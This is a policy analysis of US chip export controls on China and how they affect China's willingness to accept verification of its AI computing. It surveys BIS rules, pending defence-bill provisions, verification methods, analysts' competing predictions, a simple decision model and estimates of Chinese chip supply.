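# Whether denying China advanced chips makes it more or less willing to accept verification of its AI computing

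## What China is denied and what it would be asked to accept

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to stop Chinese buyers from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has pressed allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Over roughly the same period, researchers have developed methods one state could use to check how many AI chips another has, where they are and what they are doing. Some analysts expect a China short of chips to accept such checks, either to regain access or because it fears falling behind. Others expect it to trust Washington less, build its own chips faster and see more danger in foreign inspectors. The disagreement is hard to judge in general terms because the controls have changed direction several times and "verification" can mean anything from a satellite photograph to an inspector on a factory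 floor.

An AI chip is a processor that does an enormous number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres and call the processing power compute. Unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips have to be manufactured, shipped and powered, and few companies can make good ones. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the leading models. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, with memory from two South Korean firms and one American one, and the finest circuits depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. China has its own designers, chiefly Huawei, and factories, which work without ASML's best machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives this narrow supply chain as a reason to build verification around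 chips. The narrow supply chain also makes it feasible to deny China chips, because a handful of governments acting together can decide who buys them.

### The controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links between chips, which fell just under the limits. On 17 October 2023, BIS changed the limits to cover them. BIS said the purpose was to restrict China's ability to both buy and manufacture advanced chips.

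The United States tightened its controls again on 2 December 2024. The law firm Covington, in *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), lists new controls on equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and a wider claim of US jurisdiction over goods made abroad. BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, says the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Both aims are to hold China back, so China cannot satisfy them by changing its behaviour.

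Policy under the second Trump administration has been less steady. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits, which halted its sale to China. It reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to issue licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, and of AMD's comparable MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service.

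BIS carried this out through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips whose "total processing performance" is below 21,000. That measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. The main limit in the 2023 rules was 4,800. The exporter must certify that American customers will suffer no delay and that shipments of a product to China will not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users based in China or in seven other places. These conditions bind companies and do not require the Chinese government to do or disclose anything.

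Few chips shipped as a result. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports from licensing records that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, but that none had shipped by that month. Beijing responded coolly to both the H20 and the H200 offers, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments.

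The latest tightening covers chips that never enter China. Chinese developers had been renting compute from data centres in other countries, which the earlier rules did not clearly forbid. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a small cluster by frontier AI standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand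 and Brazil, except to qualifying American-owned recipients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times, in *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, that the four Southeast Asian countries had been hubs for compute headed for China or rented by Chinese laboratories. He cited the White House's statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Until then, chip denial had therefore limited where Chinese companies computed more than how much they computed. Whether the new rule changes that depends on enforcement, as Fedasiuk also said.

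### Three bills in the annual defence act

Everything described so far rests on agency rules, which a president can loosen as quickly as he tightens them. Congress is close to writing part of chip denial into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, which had not passed as of 4 December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. Eastland then reported, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach three chip bills to the final text, which negotiators had yet to release. She notes that Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century, so enactment is likely but not certain.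 When The Korea Times published *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* in November, the White House had commented on the bills' drafting but had not endorsed them.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would also require reporting of credible information about diversion. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, 2025). The proposed mechanism has varied between drafts. An August 2025 amendment called for location verification within a year of enactment (House Rules Committee, 2025). Another draft in the committee's files would also have accepted periodic on-site audits or certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips.

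According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would also limit remote access. Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier about a revised draft, call the ban permanent. Only the final text can settle which is right. The difference matters because a ban with an end date leaves a later administration something to offer China.

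Under the MATCH Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies over what chipmaking equipment companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron may sell to China. The administration would then impose US controls on those companies directly. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories, but the current version would let them do so with American permission.

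### A ladder of checks

Compute verification, by contrast, would require China to open itself to inspection. The two broadest technical surveys of verification methods are Scher and Thiergart's and Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. This report ranks the methods in six levels by how far the inspected state must open itself up, because that is the order that matters for willingness. Neither survey ranks them this way.

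| Rung | What it shows | What the inspected state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | That a large data centre exists, and its approximate size | Nothing, unless the verifier wants meter readings |
| Chip declarations | What the state claims to own, and where | Compile an inventory and keep it current |
| Location checks | Roughly where each responding chip is | Keep the chips connected and their security features intact |
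| Data-centre visits | Whether the declared chips are in their racks | Admit inspectors and perhaps cameras |
| Workload checks | Whether chips are doing what the operator says | Accept devices on its hardware, or hand over records for analysis |
| Chip-factory inspection | How many chips exist to be declared | Open its production lines and output records |

Remote observation is the only form of verification that a rival can carry out alone. All other forms are intrusive, in the sense that they need the inspected state's cooperation. A site's power use can help a rival estimate how many chips it runs. If each chip, with its share of cooling, takes about 1.4 kilowatts, a site drawing 100 megawatts runs at most about 70,000 of them. Satellite images cannot show what those chips compute, and Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement to more robust methods. Scher and Thiergart doubt that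 a verifier should rely on finding secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a violator could use a dozen ordinary buildings instead of a single conspicuous one.

A declaration gives inspectors a claim to check later, though it proves nothing by itself. An inspector who finds 9,000 chips in a hall learns little unless somebody has stated how many should be there. Baker and colleagues therefore split verification into two tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared computing follows the rules. It also has to confirm that no undeclared computing is going on, which is much harder.

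A location check estimates a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre. Using several servers narrows the area. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, though it gives little information while chips sit in crates or warehouses. Their rating is for enforcing export controls, where the opponent is usually a smuggler. Scher and Thiergart, who consider a hostile government, warn that anyone who extracts the secret key can fake the chip's position. A state with its own laboratories and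 unlimited access to the chip is much better able to extract the key than a smuggler is.

Inspection visits need no new technology. Inspectors could count chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration and leave cameras to check that nothing is moved, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately. But Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro put dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers where inspectors expected the real ones, which had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If private smugglers could do this, a government could do it better, so inspectors would have to switch machines on and test them as well as read their labels. Remote video tours are cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald rate them lower because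 an operator could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

Workload checks try to establish what the chips are doing, and most proposals do this by accounting for chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove what it did with 7 million of them, at most 200,000 could have gone to a forbidden training run, and the verifier can judge whether that is enough to matter. Proving how the chips were used is the hard part. Baker and colleagues consider security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that record power use so that a verifier can compare the total with the declared jobs. The verifier might also rerun a sample of the jobs, which requires a computing facility that both governments trust not to leak the code.

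Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that would not require the operator to show any code. Inspectors would limit the data passing in and out of small groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to serve users but too little for the groups to train a large model together. This would still require physical access and continued monitoring. According to both surveys, much of the rest has not been built or has not been tested against a determined cheat. If the Chinese government agreed to workload checks today, nobody could yet specify what it would eventually have to accept, because the methods are still being researched.

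Factory inspections would help a verifier find chips that China had not declared. Imported chips can be checked against the records of Nvidia and its distributors, who know roughly what they sold, but Chinese manufacturers hold the records for chips made in China. To confirm that a declaration of those chips was complete, a verifier would need to know how many wafers went into the factories and how many working chips came out, and would probably need to keep monitoring. Scher and Thiergart mention monitoring fabrication plants as one way to establish where chips are at the start. China could therefore give a reasonably complete account of its compute without factory inspections if it relied on imported chips, but not if it made its own, unless interviews, informers or espionage supplied the missing information.

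### Checks on one side and checks on both

The same verification tool can serve two different political arrangements. In a one-sided check, the United States enforces its own export law on goods it has allowed to be exported. It may send officials on an end-use check, a visit to confirm that a controlled good is where the buyer declared and is used as declared, or it may leave the work to exporters and auditors. The January 2026 conditions on H200 sales and the Chip Security Act both fit this arrangement. So does the November rule's requirement that exporters keep records of how foreign data centres screen their customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre fails to supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Nvidia is also taking some steps voluntarily.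 Eastland reports that it will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for US government audits.

In all of these cases, American data centres stay closed to inspectors. The seller can enforce the checks simply by refusing the next shipment, but this gives it no power over chips made by Huawei.

A reciprocal check enforces an agreement that also binds the United States. Chinese or international inspectors would count chips in Texas as well as in Inner Mongolia, and each side would have to trust the devices used. Anything less is unlikely to support limits on AI development itself because, as Baker and colleagues explain, a state that restrains itself while its rival does not may end up at a strategic disadvantage. Their designs therefore use hardware that both sides have vetted. Chips with a built-in American location feature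 would not meet that standard for Beijing, which has already accused Nvidia of selling chips with tracking functions.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that governments could test verification methods on export controls and later reuse them for international agreements. This is technically plausible, but it is weak evidence about whether China would accept such an agreement. A company in Shenzhen that accepts an American audit to get chips has not committed its government to anything, and a government that refuses American auditors might still accept inspectors on equal terms. Baker and colleagues raise the intermediate possibility that verified limits on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries. China would then consent to one-way checks in exchange for access to the chips.

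### What counts as willingness

Here, a government is willing to accept verification if it would sign specific terms and then carry them out. Agreeing to talk is much weaker evidence of this, because a government can join a dialogue, praise the principle of verification or propose an international body without admitting any inspectors, and can do so for unrelated reasons such as looking responsible or gaining time. Signing is better evidence, but a state can sign and then delay visas, dispute the list of sites or let the monitoring devices fail. A government shows it is willing by letting inspectors in, and by letting them in again after their first awkward finding.

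China's willingness to accept verification also varies in degree. China might file declarations but refuse visits, or admit visitors to commercial data centres but keep them out of military ones and chip factories. It might accept under a reciprocal agreement what it would reject as a condition of sale. Judging the effect of chip denial means comparing the most extensive verification China would accept on given terms with what it would accept on the same terms if it could buy chips freely, which nobody can observe. Denial could make Beijing readier to declare imported chips in exchange for more of them, and at the same time more protective of the factories it has built to do without them.

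## The competing predictions and the bargain behind them

In May 2026, the prospect of official US-China talks on AI led American analysts to argue over how denying China chips affects its willingness to cooperate. The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering talks. President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing the following week, and China then confirmed that a dialogue would take place. According to Domino Theory, a news site, some experts think such a dialogue needs sustained or tighter chip controls, and others think it needs looser ones. Most of them write about "safety dialogue" or "cooperation" and hardly mention inspectors or chip inventories, so their predictions apply to compute verification only by extension.

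### The case for a larger American lead

Chris McGuire makes the fullest case for tightening restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, earlier worked on arms control with Russia, and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He thinks Beijing currently has no reason to accept real limits. He estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States, close enough that its leaders expect to catch up, and says they treat safety talks as a way to get technology.

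McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen the controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or apply "maximum pressure", which he prefers. That means closing every loophole in the controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He argues that if China saw the gap widening and saw American AI as a grave danger to its security, it would think even modest limits on the American programme worth negotiating for. It would also keep the agreement, because it would expect a rival with better AI to catch and punish cheating. McGuire does not want to offer China chips in exchange for any of this, and says the talks should exclude export controls altogether.

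Some of McGuire's evidence works against him. He reports that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that when an American visitor to Beijing brought up US-Soviet nuclear coordination, his Chinese counterpart replied that it had not ended well for the Soviet Union. If officials in Beijing think like this, they should be more likely to suspect a trap when the rival making the offer is two years ahead than when it is eight months ahead. McGuire's argument requires their fear of American AI to grow faster than that suspicion as the American lead grows. His main historical example, the two US-Soviet agreements signed in 1963, followed a crisis that had frightened both governments, so it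 supports waiting for a shock at least as well as it supports building a lead.

He also says that nobody could verify an agreement reached today. He argues that a larger American lead in AI would help, because the United States could use its superior AI to detect violations. China might then accept limits without having to admit inspectors.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls for action against smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and sales of chipmaking equipment to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it holds that prospects for productive engagement with China are best when the American advantage is large. It argues that a leader has more influence over AI safety abroad and more leverage over Beijing. It also argues that developers in a close race feel pressure to release models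 before taking proper precautions, while governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This second argument may explain why a comfortable lead would make Washington readier to accept limits, but it does little to explain why China would become readier too. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, so tighter controls would help it commercially even if they did nothing for diplomacy.

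Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument during the Beijing summit, when he told CNBC that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is now. As Domino Theory points out, he did not say how much of the lead he attributes to export controls. The talks he was praising also followed a partial loosening of those controls, since the administration had approved sales of the H200 in January. He hoped for a modest result, a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors, which the two governments could agree on without counting China's chips.

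### The case for trading the controls or easing them

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in 2023 but changed his mind after visiting China in 2026. He told The Wire China that Biden administration officials had led him to expect little interest in AI safety there, but that the people he met raised the subject without prompting. He acknowledges that this proves little, since he had only about 30 conversations in eight days and his own translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except acceleration.

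Mallaby would not give up the controls unilaterally, but he would consider loosening them as a "sweetener" if a safety pact required it. He calls the controls an act of aggression that damages any dialogue, though he thinks talks could begin while they stay in place. Under his pact, each government would review powerful models before release and stop companies from publishing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards.

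Such a pact would need much less inspection than limits on computing would. Anybody can see whether a Chinese company has posted a model's weights online, although outsiders would struggle to tell whether a government review had been serious. China might therefore accept Mallaby's trade but still refuse chip declarations or visits to data centres.

A further difficulty with the trade is that Mallaby, who is willing to give up the controls, thinks they slow China only slightly and leave it about six months behind. If he is right, lifting them would be a small concession and should not win much in return. McGuire disagrees in a podcast debate with him, the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He says that Chinese developers all complain of a shortage of compute, and that the shortage will hurt more as models need more chips. Relief would then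 be worth a great deal to Beijing, which is why he refuses to offer it. Even if Mallaby is right that China's best models will stay close to the American ones, lifting the controls could still have some value to Beijing, because Chinese companies could need the chips to serve customers cheaply. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic about the trade, since it expects smuggling and more efficient algorithms to keep weakening the leverage that chips give Washington.

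The two also disagree about whether an opportunity was lost in 2022. Mallaby argues that the Biden administration had to choose between treating China as the enemy and recruiting it to keep AI from terrorists and criminals. McGuire replies that officials considered managing the technology jointly with China but rejected the idea, because they believed the United States could keep a lasting advantage and did not expect China to act in good faith. He concedes that Washington and Moscow quietly cooperated on the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both men therefore accept that rivals can cooperate on narrow safety measures, but they disagree about whether pressure makes such cooperation more likely.

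Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, thinks denying China advanced chips makes it less likely to accept verification. According to Domino Theory, he objects that Anthropic never explains how deeper safety cooperation would survive "sharper competitive denial". He adds that technical dialogue becomes harder when Americans publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, also blames the controls for blocking an international safety regime. It raises the possibility that Beijing might move against Taiwan instead of negotiating if it believed that American companies were close to decisive AI using chips made there, or that either government might attack the other's data centres.

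Triolo's prediction got a small test in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps, the last of which is coordination with authoritarian governments, and he addressed the difficulty of verifying compliance. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also used the essay to ask Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook full of "containment provisions", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering and confrontation. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had been similarly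 hostile to the company's May paper. These reactions fit Triolo's view that denying China chips undermines a safety offer made at the same time. But Beijing gives up nothing by publishing angry editorials, and in May it had agreed to a dialogue while most of the controls were still in force.

### Three claims inside "leverage"

People who want governments to agree on a pause in AI development also disagree about the controls, and their disagreement is relevant here because a pause would need verified limits on both sides. Defenders of the controls say that China will agree to a pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing. They argue that if Washington equalised access to compute first, Beijing would be well placed to race and would have no reason to stop, so the United States should give up its advantage only as part of a treaty. They add that the controls have already damaged trust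 between the two countries, and that easing them now would give away the advantage without restoring it.

Their opponents answer that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that the United States' general power already gives it plenty of leverage over China. They think easing the controls would restore some trust. They also point out that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed or kept the controls to negotiate a pause. Finally, they argue that China is unlikely to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place, so the limits would have to be roughly equal, and the further ahead the United States is, the more it would give up by accepting them. Successful controls might therefore make China more willing to make a deal but the United States less willing.

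Both sides of that exchange use "leverage" to mean several different things. In one sense, it is the offer of relief from the controls, so that China gets chips in return for admitting inspectors. Mallaby means this when he talks of a sweetener, and so do those who would disarm as part of a treaty. The offer works only if Washington is willing to lift the controls and Beijing believes it will.

McGuire and Anthropic rely mainly on China's fear of falling behind. In their version of the bargain, China accepts checks on itself because it wants limits on a stronger rival. The chip controls can stay in place permanently, but Washington must be ready to restrain its own programme, or at least to let Chinese inspectors look at it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes a version of this strategy. It recommends extending the American lead to increase leverage in negotiations,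 and speeding up work on verification technology to make agreements possible between parties that distrust each other.

Leverage can also mean the threat of more denial. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. This threat requires that the United States still have something to withhold that China wants. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Beijing has avoided buying H200s while it develops its own chips. Threatening to withdraw them would therefore put little pressure on China. China can also retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need, and a severe threat is less believable when carrying it out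 could hurt the United States.

These three kinds of leverage call for different policies. A government that plans to offer relief in exchange for verification should keep the controls easy to lift and strike a bargain before Chinese factories can replace the restricted chips. One that relies on fear should tighten the controls as far as it can and wait for its lead to grow. One that relies on threatening to cut off supply has to keep some supply open. A permanent ban on advanced chips, which is one reading of the AI Overwatch Act now before Congress, would suit the second policy and undermine the other two.

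### A rule for China's choice

A simple decision rule puts all these arguments on one scale. China accepts a given set of checks if

**pR + L > I + F + T**

The left side is what China expects to gain by accepting, and the right side is what it would lose, both compared with refusing. R covers a promise not to tighten the controls as well as a decision to lift them, so it also includes the threat of further denial.

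| Term | What it measures | How denial could move it |
|---|---|---|
| R | The value of relief to China | Up, by creating a shortage that relief would end; down later, as Chinese factories fill the gap |
| p | The chance that relief arrives and lasts | Up, if Washington states what would end the denial; down, if it writes denial into law or keeps changing course |
| L | The value of limits on the US programme and of being able to see into it | Up, because restraint by a stronger rival is worth more; down, if that rival offers less of it |
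| I | The disclosure cost: harm from what inspectors learn beyond compliance | Up, because China has smuggling routes and new chip factories to protect |
| F | The AI capability China gives up | Down, if it has less to give up; up, if it expects its own chips to close the gap soon |
| T | The political cost of yielding | Up, because acceptance looks like surrender to pressure |

The size of each term depends on what China is asked to sign. Disclosure harms China much less under chip declarations than under factory inspections. One-sided checks on exported chips give China no view of American data centres, so L is zero, and F may also be zero if the checks do not limit what the chips can be used for. Under a reciprocal agreement, both L and F are nonzero.

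The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the logic. Suppose that without denial, R is 0 because there is nothing to relieve, L is 3, I is 2, F is 3 and T is 1. Suppose denial then raises R to 10, L and I to 4, and T to 2, and leaves F at 3.

| Illustrative case | Gain (pR + L) | Cost (I + F + T) | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | Refuses |
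| Denial, p = 0.6 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | Accepts |
| Denial, p = 0.3 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 9 | Refuses |
| Denial, p = 0.6, R halved to 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 9 | Refuses |

With denial in place, China breaks even when 10p + 4 = 9, or p = 0.5. It accepts if it thinks relief is more likely than that and refuses if it thinks relief is less likely. The last row shows that if Chinese factories halved the value of relief, the break-even point would rise to 1. China would then refuse if it had any doubt about relief and be indifferent if it had none, unless it valued the agreement for some other reason.

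Denial can make China more willing to accept verification without making it willing enough to agree. Without denial, China would lose 3 units more than it gained by accepting. With denial and p at 0.3, the net loss is only 2 units, so China is closer to accepting but still refuses. If p is 0, the net loss grows to 5 units and denial has made China less willing. In this example, denial makes China less willing when p is below 0.2, more willing but still not enough to agree when p is between 0.2 and 0.5, and willing enough to agree when p is above 0.5.

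The rule simplifies by treating China as a single decision-maker that values an even chance of 10 units at exactly 5. A more cautious government would demand better odds, particularly because China could lose access to chips again after a dispute but could not take back what inspectors had learned. The rule also covers only China's side of the bargain. Washington might refuse a trade that Beijing would accept, and McGuire thinks it should, because the chips would strengthen Chinese AI.

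### How both camps could be right

McGuire would never offer relief, so pR is zero under his plan. With the other illustrative values unchanged, China would accept only if L rose from 4 to more than 9. That could happen if a two-year American lead frightened Beijing as much as he expects, and a fall in F would help. If the lead raised L only to 5 or 6, China would keep refusing for as long as the maximum pressure lasted.

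Mallaby's trade works if relief is worth about 10 and Beijing thinks it has better than even odds of lasting. It fails if the controls matter as little as he sometimes suggests. Triolo is right if denial mostly adds to I and T, or if Beijing trusts American promises so little that p is below 0.2. Both could be right about China at different dates, because R may be large while China lacks good chips of its own and small a few years later.

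Their policies also interfere with each other. In the example, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 3 units to China's expected gain, the same as raising L from 4 to 7. Raising p requires a promise that Beijing believes, and raising L requires a much larger American lead. If Washington builds that lead through ever tighter and more permanent controls, Beijing will find any later promise to lift them harder to believe.

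## What foreign chips are still worth to China

The value of relief, R in the decision rule, depends on how much computing power China lacks and on whether its government wants foreign suppliers to fill the gap. Chinese companies clearly want the chips, but their government, which would have to admit inspectors, has turned most of the chips away for more than a year.

### How much China makes, smuggles and rents

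Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, gave a US Senate committee some of the starkest figures in June. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, was urging senators to pass the chip bills now before Congress, so he had a reason to show that the controls were working. He said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He took this from a December 2025 article by McGuire, so the two are not independent estimates. For volume, he relied on the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, which expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of the 6.89 million it expected for the United States.

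Figures from people with other interests allow a rough check of McGuire's range. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, says in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system can rival Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on some measures. The Huawei system links 384 processors and the Nvidia system 72, so on those measures about 5.3 Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip, which is near the bottom of the range.

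Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips this year. Dividing by 5.3 gives the equivalent of about 141,000 top Nvidia chips, or 2 per cent of the American figure. An earlier Bloomberg report, relayed in MEXC's *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, said Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026. Even if Huawei met both targets, its output would be under 4 per cent of the American figure. This estimate is crude because it mixes chip generations, takes Huawei's targets at face value and leaves out smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon. But only an enormous error would bring Chinese output near American output.

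Huawei's totals may also overstate what China can make on its own. Bloomberg's figures included dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, that were already in stock. *Moolenaar* (2025), by the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, who supports the controls, argues that Huawei's flagship chip of the time was made in Taiwan and South Korea. A stockpile of foreign-made dies will eventually run out. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, does make the 950PR in China, but it gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does.

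Chinese companies make up much of the shortfall with chips they smuggle or rent. Feith cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or a third of China's compute. Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Before the November rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress expected this rented compute to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

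If smuggled chips provide a third of the computing inside China, and rented ones provide 30 per cent of all the computing Chinese firms use, together they provide about 53 per cent of that total. The two estimates have different dates and perhaps different definitions, so they only support a figure of roughly half. Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally add to that share.

Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues the opposite, that evasion is marginal and Chinese companies can manage with domestic chips. Its main example is V4, a model that DeepSeek optimised for Huawei hardware. V4 is good evidence about inference (running a finished model), where the 950PR performs best, but weaker evidence about training. A manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud said in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) that training the leading Chinese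 models still relied on Nvidia. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a more recent study that found numerical patterns in the weights of Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy.

### What Chinese companies say and pay

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. A Maybank analyst told The Straits Times that SMIC is working at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei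 conceded in September that it could not meet demand.

Executives may blame a foreign government for delays because it is convenient, so what their companies pay is better evidence of the chips' worth. In CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters source says a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or $900,000, on China's unofficial market by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Forkast, a news site relaying Reuters, put the official price at roughly $27,000 a chip, or $216,000 for eight. The server price also covers other parts, but the markup is still very large. Some of it results from Beijing's own limits on imports.

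### The H20 and H200 offers

According to MEXC, Nvidia sold roughly a million H20s in 2024. Washington allowed sales to resume in July 2025 in return for a share of the revenue, but Chinese authorities cited security concerns and told companies not to buy the chip. Brookings says Nvidia sold none after the reversal and stopped making them. By December, Beijing had barred government-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

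President Trump then offered the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Within days, ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about large orders. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials from China's planning and industry ministries called in the two companies and Tencent to ask how many chips they wanted and what they would use them for. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), one proposal the officials considered would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200.

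The January rule from BIS put this offer into effect, with its conditions on supply, volume, screening and testing, and covered only chips already on sale in the United States. BIS would still presumptively deny transfers of the same chips within China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026), so a buyer could not count on reselling them. Washington also required the chips to pass through American territory so that it could collect its 25 per cent. This may have made them less attractive, because Chinese officials feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that took that route, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

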